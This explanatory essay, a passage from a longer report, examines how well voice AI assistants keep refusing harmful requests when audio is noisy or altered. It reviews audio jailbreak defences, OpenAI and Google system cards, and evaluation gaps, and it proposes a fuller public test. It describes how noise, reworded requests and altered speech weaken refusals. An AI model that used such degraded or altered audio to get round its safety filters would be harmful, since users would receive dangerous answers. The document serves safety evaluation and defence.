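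The safety figures may also be optimistic, because hardly anyone has tested these defences against an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack around the defence. Liao and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't cover one. Lin and colleagues call some of their attacks adaptive, and SARSteer lowered the success rate of reworded requests against Kimi-Audio from 58% to 10%, but they don't describe any attack designed to defeat SARSteer. Researchers at MBZUAI argue that SPIRIT holds up against a fully informed attacker, but that attacker knew only the model and had prepared the recordings against the undefended version. ALMGuard, the protective sound pattern, looked similarly strong until its developers tested it against an attacker who knew the pattern.

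Most of these methods also require access to the model's hidden states or weights, so a company that rents a closed voice model can use only the defensive prompt.

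## How commercial voice assistants are protected and tested

A company that rents a closed voice model depends on the safety filters its developer built. It learns about them mainly from the system card, which the developer publishes with a new model to describe its risks, safeguards and test results. (Google calls its version a model card.) These cards are also the main public evidence on whether the assistants people use keep refusing harmful requests when audio quality drops, but they contain very little on that question.

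### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, lists audio robustness among the risks for which safeguards were still at an early stage. During testing, OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that the model became less safe when the recording was poor or contained background noise or echo. Interrupting the model while it spoke, intentionally or not, had a similar effect. The card doesn't report how often these failures occurred.

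GPT-4o also occasionally began imitating the user's voice, possibly because of noise. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from people in noisy places, such as moving cars.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a varied set of voices so that it would treat all speakers alike. A moderation classifier, separate from the model, checked transcripts of the user's speech and the model's replies, and the system blocked output in certain high-severity categories. It also blocked the reply if the transcript of a request contained erotic or violent language. Another classifier checked the audio of the model's replies and stopped the output if the voice differed from the preset ones. Because the filter for harmful requests relied on transcripts, it could fail whenever a transcript was wrong.

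To measure safety, OpenAI converted its existing text tests to speech with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, and graded transcripts of the spoken answers. The model gave safe answers to 99% of the typed requests and, after rounding, 100% of the spoken ones. It refused 11% of the harmless requests when they were typed and 9% when they were spoken. OpenAI also compared three of its own voices with 27 voice samples from English speakers from many countries and found no difference in safety behaviour.

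These are good results for clean speech. But OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent what users send, and it listed intonation, emotional tone, background noise and several people talking at once as possible gaps. The measured tests did not include noise, even though it was one of the conditions in which testers had noticed weaker safety.

### What protects GPT-Live

GPT-Live-1 became the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users in July 2026, and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, became the default for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If it detects a possible danger, it can steer the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In more serious cases, it can end the call.

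This design is more flexible than blocking a finished reply, and it suits a model that listens and speaks at the same time. However, OpenAI doesn't explain whether the new checks analyse a transcript, the sound or both, so an outsider can't predict how noise or whispering would affect them.

GPT-Live can also pass difficult work to another OpenAI model, which has its own safety training. The card doesn't describe the handover, but if GPT-Live passes on a written version of the request, an angry or frightened voice can't influence the second model directly. Requests that GPT-Live answers itself don't get this protection.

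### How GPT-Live scored

OpenAI tested the new models and those behind Advanced Voice Mode, its previous voice system, on two sets of requests. One set came from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech. Each cell gives the old model's safety score followed by the new one's, where 1 is the best possible score.

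| Category | Users' recordings, main model | Users' recordings, mini | Synthetic, main model | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
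| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |

GPT-Live-1 improved greatly on illicit behaviour in both sets, but its results in the other categories differ between them. Averaged over the six categories the sets share, its score rose 22 points on synthetic requests but only 4 on users' recordings. Nearly all of that 4-point gain came from illicit behaviour, since its average across the other five categories rose only from 0.918 to 0.922.

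OpenAI says that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous than the synthetic requests, and that some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer. It warns that success on synthetic requests may not carry over to ordinary use. Another possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI wrote the synthetic requests from its safety policies, which presumably guide the training as well. Because the two sets differ in wording and length as well as sound, the gap does not establish whether acoustics played a part.

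OpenAI writes that it transcribes the users' audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response. This description leaves unclear whether the model received the recordings or the transcripts. If it received the transcripts, the test left out the sound, including any noise and emotion in the recordings. The test included these only if the model received the recordings and OpenAI used the transcripts just for grading.

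The comparison with the old system is also biased towards the new one, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old models handled badly. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of requests and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0 and the second 0.90, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was much looser than that, since the old models still scored well in several categories, but it biases the comparison in the same direction.

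OpenAI publishes no sample sizes, although one of its remarks allows a rough estimate. It describes the fall in GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance, from 0.88 to 0.82, as not statistically significant. For two separate samples of $n$ recordings, the usual test statistic is

$$z=\frac{0.88-0.82}{\sqrt{(0.88\cdot 0.12+0.82\cdot 0.18)/n}},$$

which passes the conventional threshold of 1.96 once $n$ exceeds about 270. So that category probably held a few hundred recordings at most. If OpenAI had divided them among several kinds of noise, each group would have been too small to reveal anything but a large effect.

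### What the card leaves out

The card contains no separate result for perturbed audio. OpenAI lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the subjects of its red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but doesn't report which perturbations they tried or how often any of them worked. The red teaming began before the model had any safety training, and two more rounds followed as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI concludes that its fixes for the problems it found are "robust". The problems it names are sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it doesn't say whether noise or echo was ever one of them.

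There is no over-refusal rate either, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4o, so part of the improvement could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

OpenAI reports more about attacks on its other models than about attacks on GPT-Live. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, October 2026) has separate sections on robustness, jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks, while the GPT-Live card has no equivalent sections.

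### Google's cards

Google launched its newest live voice models in September 2026. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) call them the company's most advanced live dialogue models yet. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, updated on 24 September. The March card for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Flash Live shows how Google reported on audio safety until then, but the later card may fill some of its gaps.

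Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports scores on three tests of ability but none on safety, so it doesn't show how often the model refused harmful spoken requests. It lists kinds of evaluation, including automated and human checks during training, assessments by specialist teams and a review before release. It also names six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including hate speech and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Flash Live is based.

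For the most severe risks, Google DeepMind relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more capable than Flash Live. Pro didn't reach the company's danger thresholds, so Google considers Flash Live unlikely to reach them. This reasoning is sensible for dangerous abilities but not for refusals, because a less capable model can easily be worse at refusing harmful requests, particularly on kinds of input that the stronger model's tests didn't include.

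On Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, Flash Live scored 95.9% when set to think at length and 70.5% when set to think as little as possible. Developers of voice products have good reason to choose a fast setting, so a refusal rate measured in a safety test at the slow setting might not apply to their products.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the translation model can have trouble identifying the language of people with non-native accents and may not ignore all background noise. The card includes no safety scores.

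| Published in the card itself | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scores for spoken requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Over-refusal rate | Yes | No | No |
| Safety compared across voices | Yes, in English | No | No |
| Test based on users' recordings | No | Yes | No |
| Safety scores for noisy or altered speech | No | No | No |
| Same requests with and without outside filters | No | No | No |

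### What outsiders can infer

A high score on clean synthetic speech is good evidence that refusals carry over from text to easily understood speech, but weak evidence about anything harder. For example, Fun-Audio-Chat never failed on plain speech but often did once Feng and colleagues varied the speaking style and language. Clean speech also makes a transcript filter look more reliable than it would be on a noisy street.

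Synthetic speech is still worth using because it lets developers change the voice while keeping the words fixed, and test dangerous requests that users rarely make. The testing is flawed when developers use only one clean version of the speech or don't check the results against people speaking naturally.

Red teaming without outside filters measures the model's own tendency to refuse, which is worth knowing but can differ greatly from the safety of the product. If $U_{\text{model}}$ is the unsafe-response rate of the model alone and the outside filters stop a share $s$ of its harmful answers, then

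$$U_{\text{product}}=U_{\text{model}}\,(1-s).$$

In an invented example, a model in a quiet room gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests and the filters stop 80% of those answers, so users receive harmful answers to 1.2% of the requests. In traffic noise, the model's rate rises to 9% and the filters stop only 40%, so the rate for users rises to 5.4%. A test of the model alone would find that noise increased failures by half, although the failures reaching users more than quadrupled. If the filters instead coped well with noise, the same test would make the product look more dangerous than it is.

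A claim that a voice assistant is "robust" can't be checked without the number of attempts. If testers try 20 altered recordings and none draws a harmful answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 2,000 recordings and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 0.15%. Both figures assume that the recordings are a random sample. Red teamers usually look for weak points and follow up whatever seems promising, which helps them find failures but makes their results a poor estimate of how often failures occur.

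The GPT-Live card is evidence that OpenAI's voice models have become much better at refusing clear requests for illicit help. It is unknown whether noise and echo still weaken their refusals, as they seemed to in 2024.

### What a sufficient public test would report

Outside researchers could now run much of the missing test. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, developers have been able to put the model into their own products since September 2026, including telephone services, where poor sound is common. But only OpenAI can switch off its filters, so researchers would need the company's cooperation for the full comparison.

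The test should use the same words in every sound condition, and the same speakers where possible, so that testers can count individual changes as well as compare averages. Suppose that of 500 harmful requests, 20 get a safe answer in quiet and a harmful one in traffic noise, while 5 change the other way. The unsafe-response rate has risen by 3 percentage points. If noise made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Commercial models can also give different answers to the same recording, so testers should replay the quiet recordings to see how many answers change by chance.

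Tests of voice assistants should include traffic noise, background voices, echo and a phone line, as well as accents and whispered, hurried, angry and frightened speech, and should report a result for each condition. A separate test should cover computed changes to the audio, using an attacker who adapts to the defenses.

People who haven't seen the requests should listen to the recordings and report what the speaker wants. The developer would publish the share of recordings the listeners understood in each condition, with a separate unsafe-response rate for those recordings. Harmful answers to speech that listeners couldn't understand should also be reported separately, since they are closer to hidden commands.

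When testers try each request more than once, the report should give both the average failure rate per attempt and the share of requests that failed at least once. Testers must try the quiet recordings as many times as the noisy ones.

Testers should run harmless requests, including some on sensitive subjects, through all the same conditions. They should count wrongly ended calls separately from ordinary refusals, because the user loses the whole conversation. In 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that its check on the model's voice was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

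Testers should run all of these tests twice, once with the outside filters and once without. When a filter interrupts an answer, they need to record how much the user had already heard, because stopping a set of instructions after the crucial step doesn't protect anyone. Their report should also state the date, the model version, the thinking setting and whether the model could pass work to another model.

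A large AI company could easily run such a test. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, six sound conditions, five attempts and two filter settings, it would take 60,000 short conversations. At 20 seconds each, that is about 333 hours of audio, which computers can process in parallel. If three people each spent a minute listening to every one of the 6,000 recordings, that would add 300 hours of work.

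Developers have a fair reason to withhold the recordings, the exact settings and the most effective computed changes, because these could help attackers. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the failure rate for traffic noise, which any user can discover by talking to an assistant near a busy road. Qian and Li published failure rates for each delivery they tried on Qwen2-Audio while keeping their audio and code private, and a company could do the same.
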